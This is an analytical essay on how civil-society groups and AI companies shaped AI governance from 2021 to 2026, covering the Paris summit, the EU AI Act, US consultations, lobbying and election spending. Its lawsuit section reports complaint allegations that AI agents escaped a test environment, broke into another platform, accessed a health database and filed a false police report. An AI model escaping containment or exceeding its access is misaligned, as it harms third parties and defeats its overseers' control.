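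If the consultation had real influence, it was most likely on jobs and energy. Officials had made work one of the summit's five themes, so the consultation probably did not put jobs on the agenda, though it might have shaped the network of observatories. Energy was not one of the five themes, but participants had supported limiting AI's environmental impact, and both the subject and a new observatory then appeared in the statement. The drafters also cited an older agreement, the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, so France may have raised sustainability anyway. A draft from before November 2024, or an official who remembered adding the passage, could settle the question.

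The votes seem to have had little effect on what governments emphasised. Their statement listed wider access to AI as the first priority and the public-interest platform as the first action, although participants in the consultation had been divided on both. The organisers responded to this division by recommending public-interest projects in fields with broad support, such as healthcare and climate. The statement contained no commitment to monitor AI's spread or limit AI to particular uses, which were two of the main popular ideas.

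Leaving out thresholds and a report card on companies' promises is also telling, because both would have exposed particular companies to public judgment. Neither request was new or unusual. Governments had themselves promised in Seoul to work on thresholds, and the report card would have been an official version of the tracker that the Midas Project was about to publish.

### The meetings around the summit

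France modelled the Paris summit on the UN's climate conferences. It invited 100 countries and added four days of scientific and cultural activities, so campaigners could often meet as part of the summit.

Shortly before the summit, Sciences Po's technology policy centre, which had helped to run the consultation, hosted the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS). Nearly 300 academics, civil-society experts and activists compared ways of involving people in designing, studying and testing AI systems. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) explain the organisers' reasoning in *Civil Society*. They compare civil society to the Third Estate of 1789, whose delegates represented at least 97 per cent of France but had one vote in three. They argue that governments competing for investment can get stuck in a race that leaves them all worse off, and that adding another player may change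 the outcome.

That argument works only if the new player has something to offer or withhold. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro partly concede this when they say that civil society still lacks methods that produce comparable results, alliances with regulators, and funding secure enough to keep it independent. PAIRS at least continued after its first meeting. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) presents a joint submission from PAIRS and the campaign for a Citizens' Track to the UN meeting of July 2026.

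The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris at about the same time. It was a research conference about what could go wrong with AI, unlike PAIRS, which had gathered people who wanted the public to take part in AI. The association's name combines "safe" and "ethical", two words that people had set against each other in 2023. The programme was similarly broad and included a talk by the economist Joseph Stiglitz on economic risks. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* lists the conference with a second scientific conference and discussions among the national AI safety institutes.

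Other meetings were more openly critical of the official programme. On 5 February the think tank Renaissance Numérique published an appeal, *Global AI governance* (2025), which more than 40 experts eventually signed. It called for civil society to have a more meaningful part in global AI governance, even though the official consultation had just ended. On 11 February the think tank helped to organise a side event on the same subject with The Future Society, Wikimedia France, Connected by Data and others. Renaissance Numérique (2025) then surveyed 40 civil-society organisations and concluded that the summit had only partly closed the gaps. Some groups concerned with catastrophic risk also met on the sidelines to discuss how people might lose control of advanced AI.

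Knott asked how the content of these events could get into what leaders signed. Usually it could not, because the text was already fixed. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had endorsed the statement by 19:09 on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. In *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts*, Komaitis (2025) compared hosting such a summit to hosting the Olympics and wanted organisers to redesign outsiders' role. The side events were useful for meeting allies, as the UN's parallel forums had been, but people who wanted to change the text needed to reach the drafters by January.

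### Who refused to sign

The Canadian government's list of signatories has 58 countries, including China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counts 61 countries. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Some other countries that had backed the Bletchley Declaration also did not sign, and Wildeford names Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*.

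The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. RUSI reports widespread speculation that the Americans objected partly to the wording on diversity and inclusion. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and attacked countries that wanted burdensome rules.

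Safety campaigners could take some comfort from the British explanation, but "national security" could mean many things, and the government did not publicly ask for the missing follow-up on the Seoul commitments. The American refusal mattered more for companies' behaviour because nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories were headquartered in the United States. Without American support, even a much stronger statement would have done little to constrain them.

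### Did the wider agenda weaken safety?

On a favourable reading, the Paris summit corrected Bletchley's neglect of harms that people already faced. Müller and Spielkamp, who direct the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the sustainability of AI had entered international politics for good. Governments also listed "avoiding market concentration" among their aims, whereas the Bletchley Declaration had offered nothing to campaigners against monopolies. In *The AI Action Summit*, Partnership on AI welcomed a pledge that covered the rights of data workers, who label the material used to train AI, and said its own guidelines had informed the pledge. Computer Weekly found agreement that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI, though with no guarantee that the more socially useful ones would win.

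A hostile reading of the Paris summit is that France put commerce ahead of caution. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". In RUSI's account, the organisers sidelined the 100 scientists behind the *International AI Safety Report*, the successor to the "State of the Science" report that governments had agreed on at Bletchley. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes industry and investors showing off products and seeking business, while everybody else seemed to be at "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Many civil-society organisations had been enthusiastic after Bletchley but were extremely disappointed by Paris. Even Müller and Spielkamp remarked on the billion-dollar promises and the noise of Big Tech's parties.

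Both readings describe things that happened. The disagreement is over whether the first caused the second, and the case for that is weak. Bletchley lasted two days and had about 150 participants, so a session on hiring software might have displaced one on biological weapons. Paris had nearly a week of events, so an hour for companies to report on their frameworks would have displaced very little, but the organisers left it out.

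The people the consultation brought in also wanted safety. They asked for human control of AI, a scientific panel on risks, thresholds and a report card on companies. The summit's leaders rejected or weakened much of what both camps wanted, including mandatory efficiency standards, which have nothing to do with extinction. This suggests that the hosts' interest in investment, and a new American government hostile to regulation, harmed safety more than adding jobs and energy to the programme did. Leading companies were also starting to talk more about competitiveness.

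The wider agenda may still have made safety easier to drop. The British government had called its meeting an AI Safety Summit and could hardly have avoided the subject. The French had five themes, including "trust", so they could limit safety to one respectful paragraph in the statement and praise for Bletchley and Seoul. People who cared about other subjects did not necessarily do better. Experts at the summit called it a missed opportunity in Pascale Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'* (2025), and a participant quoted in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* used the same phrase about global inequality. Subjects could now get into the statement much more easily than at Bletchley, but governments rarely made commitments on them that anyone could later check.

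## Civil-society organisations in law-making from 2021 to 2026

The statements that governments signed at Bletchley and Paris were not legally binding. Campaigners who wanted rules that a regulator or court could enforce had to work on legislation, which is slower and gets less press. From 2021 to 2026, they drafted clauses and argued for them, supplied officials with evidence, spoke for people affected by AI systems, checked whether companies kept their promises, and went to court.

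### One demand in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Most of its duties fell on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores benefit claims. Makers would have to manage risks, document their systems and check them against the rules before selling them. Organisations that bought the systems would mainly have to follow the instructions and watch for faults.

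Rights groups thought this missed much of the danger, because the harm a system does depends on who uses it and how. The same scoring software might do little damage where a caseworker reviews every score, but a great deal where payments stop automatically. In November 2021, European Digital Rights (a network of digital-rights groups) and more than 100 other organisations published a joint statement on the proposal. They demanded, among other things, that anyone using a high-risk system first carry out and publish a fundamental-rights impact assessment, a written account of whom the system will affect, which of their rights it could infringe, and what the user will do about it.

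The table follows the demand through three versions of the law.

| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Nobody | Almost every user of a high-risk system | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance |
| Role of affected people | None | Users must try to involve their representatives and allow six weeks for replies | A suggestion in the preamble that users could involve them |
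| Publication | None | A summary, mainly from public authorities | A summary from public authorities in an EU database, with police and migration entries closed to the public |

A benefits office that scores its claimants therefore has to make an assessment, while a private employer that uses software to reject job applicants does not. The coalition won a new legal duty but failed to extend it to most of the private sector or to guarantee that the people affected would have a say.

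The dated texts are fairly good evidence that the coalition had influence. The duty was missing from the proposal, the coalition asked for it seven months later, and Parliament then adopted a version close to the request. Member states had left it out of their draft in December 2022, so the final clause looks like a compromise between them and Parliament. But the EU expert group had already told developers in its 2019 guidelines to assess effects on rights, so the coalition did not invent the idea. A group of academics also publicly appealed for the assessment in September 2023, during the last round of talks. Parliament might have adopted something similar without the campaigners, though probably later and in a weaker form.

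They did worse on facial recognition. Many of the same groups wanted a complete ban on police identifying people by their faces in public places. The final Act bans police from doing this in real time, except to find missing people, prevent attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes. The Commission's original proposal had much the same exceptions.

### A closed treaty and an open code

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, was negotiating a treaty on AI during the same period. Civil-society groups had observer seats on the negotiating committee. In January 2023 the committee moved the drafting to a smaller group, open only to states that might sign the treaty. Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, reported that the United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. The civil-society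 groups could still comment when a draft came back to the full committee, but they were not present when governments negotiated the wording. The UN had long kept such groups out of negotiations by labelling sessions "informal".

Governments adopted the treaty in May 2024. It lets each country decide whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or deal with them through "other measures", and it exempts activities that protect national security. Civil-society groups had campaigned publicly against both provisions. Seats in the drafting group might not have helped them change the text, because the United States could refuse to sign a treaty that bound its companies, and observers had nothing comparable to withhold. Companies had no seats in the drafting group either, so the exclusion of civil-society groups is poor evidence that officials favoured business.

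The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice spells out how they can comply. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part. Participants commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The chairs also held separate workshops for the model providers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that everyone else was limited to large online meetings, where they could post questions and vote for other people's.

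There was a case for holding separate sessions with providers on technical questions, such as how to test a model for help with bioweapons. The providers would have to carry out the code, and they knew which tests were feasible. Signing was also voluntary, so a code that they all rejected would have achieved little, and Meta refused to sign even the final version. But these reasons don't justify giving providers better access when the question was which dangers the code should cover.

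That question mattered to rights groups. Large-scale discrimination was on an early list of dangers that every signatory would have to assess, but the chairs removed it from the compulsory list in the March 2025 draft. The code that the Commission published in July 2025 lists four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have much more freedom to decide which ones count. Officials had also left discrimination to other bodies when they set the agenda at Bletchley. The drafts alone don't show whether the chairs cut discrimination at the providers' request or because they thought it arises mostly from how people use a model, which other parts of the Act regulate.

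The treaty and the code suggest that the number of participants is a poor measure of access, because a small group that meets with the drafters has more opportunity to change a draft than a much larger group that can only submit written comments.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to revise much of this legislation. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package that would amend the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), its rules on cookies, its Data Act and the AI Act, intended to save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

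The AI part moved quickly. The European Parliament announced in June that members had approved it, together with a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Governments gave final approval by the end of the month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new regulation gives users and makers of most high-risk systems another 16 months to comply, until 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Some other systems have until August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and took effect in August 2026.

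The fundamental-rights assessment is one of the rules for high-risk systems, so it is delayed too. Benefits offices will not have to complete these assessments until six years after the coalition asked for them.

Rights groups could count the ban on nudifier apps as a gain. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the changes also restrict AI-made images of child sexual abuse and lighten the obligations of smaller organisations. People who wanted a weaker law were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time. Raposo is right that the duties mostly survived. But the delay gives opponents 16 more months to argue for cutting them, and campaigners have to use that time to defend a clause they had already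 won.

Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, reported in October that talks on the rest of the package were in their final stages, with Ireland in the chair, and that critics called the package deregulation. The changes to the GDPR may matter as much to a benefits claimant as the AI Act does, because the GDPR already gives people some protection against decisions that a computer makes alone.

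### Who supplies the evidence

In the public comments that Tran and colleagues studied, businesses cited less evidence than civil society did. The 2,664 comments came from 40 consultations held by ten federal agencies, and the researchers included only consultations to which the agency had eventually responded with a document such as a report or guidance. Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other group.

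The researchers wanted to count every source that a comment cited. Four of them first marked up the same six comments to check that they agreed on what a citation was. They then marked up another 101 by hand, which gave them 4,813 examples. They wrote separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and compared its results with their own. The model found about 90 per cent of the sentences that cited something, and about 82 per cent of those it reported were correct. Simple rules sorted most of the sources into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites. A second model searched the web to classify the rest. The researchers kept the half of its answers with the highest confidence and classified the other sources themselves. They checked 623 of the answers they had kept, and 620 were right.

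Longer comments cite more sources, so the comparison holds length constant. A business comment of average length cited about four sources. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every source a business cited in a comment of the same length. A dagger marks differences from business that could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
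| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1† | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8† |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2† |

According to the study's summary, civil society, universities and government bodies cited more legal sources as well as more research, but in the detailed results only civil society and trade associations clearly cited more law. Trade associations represent companies, and they cited law at more than three times the rate of individual firms, which qualifies the main finding. Some companies may leave the legal argument to their association, in which case industry as a whole supplies more evidence than the row for businesses indicates.

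Tran and colleagues had expected companies to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier public-health study. About half of the business comments cited something by the commenter's own organisation, but this was not significantly more than in other groups. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil-society organisations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 49 per cent for civil society. About 42 per cent of all the research cited had not been peer reviewed, which is normal in a field where results appear online long before a journal accepts them.

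The study describes civil-society commenters as "honest brokers", who give officials more options by drawing on many kinds of sources. This goes beyond its evidence, because the researchers did not examine what the citations were used for, and a campaigner can cite thirty papers that all support the same conclusion. A business may also cite few sources because it is describing its own factory or software, which it knows best.

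Comments may have no effect on regulation even when they cite plenty of evidence. Many of the consultations never led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no final rules to compare with the comments. They cite research on other subjects by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. If the same is true of AI, businesses may gain more influence by citing four sources than charities do by citing nine. Tran and colleagues also cite a survey in which 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency valued comments with data and technical recommendations, but this does not show that the officials acted on them.

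### Ten thousand comments on one plan

The largest consultation on American AI policy began in February 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. The White House received 10,068 comments. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the comments by who wrote them and by outlook. They also closely read 45 comments from organisations.

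The comments show the same division over the meaning of "safety" as the dispute about Bletchley. Companies proposed voluntary frameworks and partnerships with government and rarely mentioned discrimination, while civil-society groups asked who would be safe and who would decide. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, for example, cited wrongful arrests, loan refusals and worse healthcare, and wanted legally enforced audits for bias.

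Companies disagreed. OpenAI and Meta warned against layers of regulation, and Google joined them in asking for federal law to override state laws. IBM and Microsoft emphasised trust and documentation more. Anthropic was an exception among the large companies because it wanted the government to require tests of models for dangers to national security.

The study's headline numbers are much less useful. It counts 9,318 comments as "civil society", but that category includes private individuals, governments, trade associations and companies outside the technology industry, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. It counts only 265 comments from technology companies and their investors. These figures would be badly misleading as a comparison of campaigners with companies. The study also calls the comments a representative snapshot of American opinion, although people chose whether to comment.

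It appeared in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it could not measure which comments affected the plan. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, later compared the plan with the comments. The plan took up a widely shared request for government to work with companies, universities and civil society. It went further than commenters had suggested on building data centres, partly by reducing environmental regulation.

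Many groups had expected to lose and prepared an alternative. Fortune (2025) reported that 95 organisations, including unions, parents' groups and privacy campaigners, called for a "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the official plan came out. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which helped lead the effort, expected the official version to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". The rival plan gave journalists a second document to report on, but it came too late to change the official plan.

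Other governments have also collected comments without showing what they did with them. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia received 510 submissions, the American consultation on openly available models received 326, and Colombia received 73. Aaronson and Moreno looked for evidence that officials had used the submissions and concluded that the officials were "unwilling and unable to create a feedback loop". They also criticise the governments for hearing from far less than one per cent of their people, a harsh test, since consultations are meant to collect arguments and information rather than votes. Australia also held roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people.

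California handled a smaller consultation better. A draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out in March 2025 and received over 60 responses. Universities, business and civil society each submitted at least a quarter of them. The final version has a chapter that summarises the criticism and explains what changed. Readers can check that chapter by comparing the two versions, which is more than the organisers of the AI summits have usually offered.

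### Speaking for affected people and checking promises

The Leadership Conference could report wrongful arrests because its member organisations hear from the people involved. Other organisations run mass campaigns so that affected people can speak for themselves, but American consultations are poorly suited to this. Tran and colleagues reproduce two comments from one campaign, one by an animation artist and the other by the owner of a small business serving the entertainment industry. Both object, in nearly the same words, that AI companies had trained systems on their work without consent or payment. Tran and colleagues removed such comments from their study as duplicates. Earlier research had found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules.

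That was reasonable for a study of citations, but it shows how the procedure favours people who can write like lawyers. The artist's knowledge is first-hand, so there is no source to cite. A union or charity can help by collecting many such accounts, checking them and turning them into a proposal for a specific clause that officials can use.

Checking promises requires information that companies and agencies often withhold. The Midas Project could grade companies on their Seoul commitments only because the commitments required them to publish information. Once the AI Act's delayed rules apply, watchdogs will be able to look up many public-sector uses of high-risk AI in the EU database and complain to a regulator if an assessment is missing. They will see much less about police and migration systems, where mistakes can deprive people of their freedom.

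### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the online-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and from letting AI systems independently carry out or direct research into such systems.

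The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort of the community at large. They argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its unsafe products as inevitable.

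The first of their two kinds of evidence is a series of incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the hundreds of AI agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later. The complaint also alleges that agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

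The second kind is what company leaders have said. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go really badly. It also cites a warning to investors that Anthropic had filed that same week, which said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The plaintiffs agree with these statements, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

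In 2023 many campaigners suspected that companies talked about extinction to gain influence and avoid rules on present harm. In this case, a consumer group and a child-safety campaign accept the companies' description of the danger and treat it as an admission. If the argument succeeds, it will show that corporate framing can be used against the companies that spread it. Executives could also learn to say less in public about risks, which would be bad for everyone else.

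California's law lets a judge order a company to stop an unfair practice, but the plaintiffs, as private parties, must first show that the practice cost them money or property. The state's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff time to deal with the practice, but the companies are likely to dispute whether these groups did. Getting an order to halt all five companies would be harder still. A judge who found that OpenAI had contained its agents carelessly could order better containment, but would need further reasons to halt every company. An executive's warning about the future may help show that a company knew of a danger, but it doesn't prove that a particular practice is unfair today. An order would also leave developers outside the case free to continue.

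Florida had also gone to court in September, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states sued the company in October. After Florida's request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models. It attributed the pause to an incident in which a research model had gained limited access to the internet, rather than to the lawsuit. No court had ruled on the non-profits' request by early December 2026.

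A lawsuit can be useful even if it fails. If it survives its first challenges, the companies may have to hand over internal documents. Such documents proved earlier suspicions about the tobacco companies. A lawsuit can also put pressure on legislators. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that the plaintiffs filed just after an election that gave control of Congress to Democrats who wanted to regulate AI.

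### Unelected, dependent on donors and short of staff

The people who run these organisations are unelected, but this matters little for most of their work because they only make proposals. Members of the European Parliament, whom voters can remove, voted on the fundamental-rights assessment. The lack of an electoral mandate matters more in the San Francisco case, where four groups are asking a judge to impose a halt that no legislature has voted for. They can reply that a legislature passed the law they rely on and that the companies' leaders are also unelected. This is a good defence of their right to sue but a weaker argument for the halt, because people usually expect elected politicians to decide whether to stop a whole line of technology.

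Dependence on donors is the more practical worry, because a campaign can lose its staff when a foundation decides to stop funding it, whatever the merits of its case. Open Society Foundations had supported many European rights groups. In the summer of 2023, as the AI Act was entering its final negotiations, it told its partners that it would end much of its work inside the EU.

Funding for this work has grown. Ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest in November 2023, and in October 2025 a group that included several of them started Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years. Eight large technology companies had spent $36 million on lobbying in Washington by the summer of 2025, according to figures from the non-profit Issue One, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. These sums are hard to compare, because the foundations'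 $100 million a year also has to pay for research, education and cultural projects, while the companies' figure leaves out their research, their advertising and most of what they spend through trade associations.

Some of the foundations' money also came from technology. One funder, the Omidyar Network, belongs to the founder of eBay. Donors rarely need to give orders to influence a group's work, because groups know which projects are likely to get a grant. The usual remedies are to disclose funders and to have many of them. Public Citizen goes further and refuses money from companies and governments, which is easier for an organisation with many individual supporters than for a small new one.

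The shortage of staff is easier to see in the records. In the consultations that Aaronson and Moreno examined, non-profits and charities made 65 of the published submissions in Australia and 17 in the United States. Civil-society organisations made three in Colombia. The same small teams may also have to follow the code of practice, the Omnibus, a treaty and a summit. Each has its own experts, drafts and deadlines, and a company can assign a different person to each.

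Civil-society organisations usually save effort by working in coalitions. One group follows policing, another follows work, and many sign the result, as more than 100 did in 2021. But coalitions have gaps where no member has expertise, and the final days of a negotiation move too fast for 100 organisations to agree on a position. Officials could do more about these problems than campaigners can. They could allow more than a few weeks for comments, pay small organisations for their time, and avoid reopening a law before its main duties have come into force.

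## How companies' influence and message changed from 2024 to 2026

AI companies rarely lack staff for these negotiations, and between 2024 and 2026 they also greatly increased their spending on lobbying and elections. In 2023, several company leaders had warned governments about catastrophe, but by 2025 they talked mostly about innovation and competition with China. In 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides of the debate over regulation.

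### The channels of influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes the channels through which an industry can influence policy. They asked experts in 17 interviews which channels mattered most for AI in the United States. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts named each channel.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
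|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials through meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information, or release only favourable examples | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical expertise and famous executives | 7 |
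| Media capture | Pay for sponsored content, co-host events and cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt the work of a rule-making body | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Companies set the agenda partly by telling officials at workshops which risks mattered, and partly by writing safety policies that could become the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more of. A policy expert at a British think tank said these debates leave out groups with a political stake in the outcome.

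Industry ties were common even among critics. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind. A large percentage had. Only one expert mentioned information overload, which fits what Tran and colleagues later found in public comments.

The numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned each channel, which is a poor measure of how powerful it is. The experts chose from a list the interviewer showed them. Ten of the 17 interviews were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and none of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Company staff would have had reasons to play down their employers' influence, but they also know the most about what their employers intended.

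Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They were mainly worried about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. This counts against the popular theory of 2023 that AI companies wanted licences to keep out newcomers. But one expert's reason for doubting it was that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products, which is much less true now. A rule can also burden newcomers without any company intending it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms, which might be unable to comply.

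The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and the answers on donations are the most out of date. One expert cited the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would support politicians who shared its views on technology. Another thought donations were not yet a dominant channel of influence but probably would become one.

### Lobbying and election money

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) added up the federal lobbying spending that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia are required to disclose. The three spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

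The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*, Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. These totals include lobbying on subjects other than AI and exclude lobbying of state governments, where much of the fight over AI law has taken place.

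Election spending grew faster. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not co-ordinate with candidates. Several totals are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors | Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) |
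| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress | Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates | Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* |
| $21.3 million | The part of that $50.7 million spent on a single candidate in New York | Sledge |

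The two networks wanted different laws. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company has given millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it spend none of the money on elections. The side opposed to regulation had some very rich donors, but the head of Alliance for Secure AI Action exaggerated in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

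The candidate in New York was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could really claim to have changed the district's position on AI.

Leading the Future then became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency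 super PACs spent on competitive races had backed losing candidates. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results may understate the influence the money bought. A donation to a candidate certain to win can still get the donor a friendly hearing later. A legislator in another state who saw $8.1 million spent on defeating Bores might also quietly drop an AI bill. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to interview legislators and compare the bills they planned with the ones they introduced.

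### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on non-profits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven recipients that October. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop its conversion into a more conventional company, and it wanted to know whether he was behind some of the opposition.

One recipient was Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The subpoena also covered documents about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that Encode had involved itself in the case by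 filing a brief on Musk's side.

Kwon's reply explains why OpenAI asked about Encode's funding, but it is less convincing about the messages on a state bill. It does little to explain the subpoena to the Midas Project, the group that graded companies on their Seoul commitments. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, denied receiving any funding from Musk and said OpenAI had asked for a record of everyone the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

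Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so none of this proves that OpenAI meant to silence anyone. But whatever the intent, a subpoena can take up much of a small group's time, and sources may stop talking to a group whose records could end up with the company they criticise. Johnston also said that the dispute had made it hard for the Midas Project to get insurance. Legal pressure on campaigners doesn't clearly fit any of the channels of influence that Wei and colleagues list, because those run through officials or intermediaries such as universities and the press.

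### From catastrophe to competition

In 2024, a California bill called SB 1047 became the first serious American test of the companies' support for safety regulation. It would have placed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts the industry's fight against the bill with the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed that August to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. On this reading, companies supported safety work they led but resisted when a legislature tried to make it compulsory. OpenAI fits that description well, because it opposed SB 1047 and preferred federal rules. California's governor vetoed the bill.

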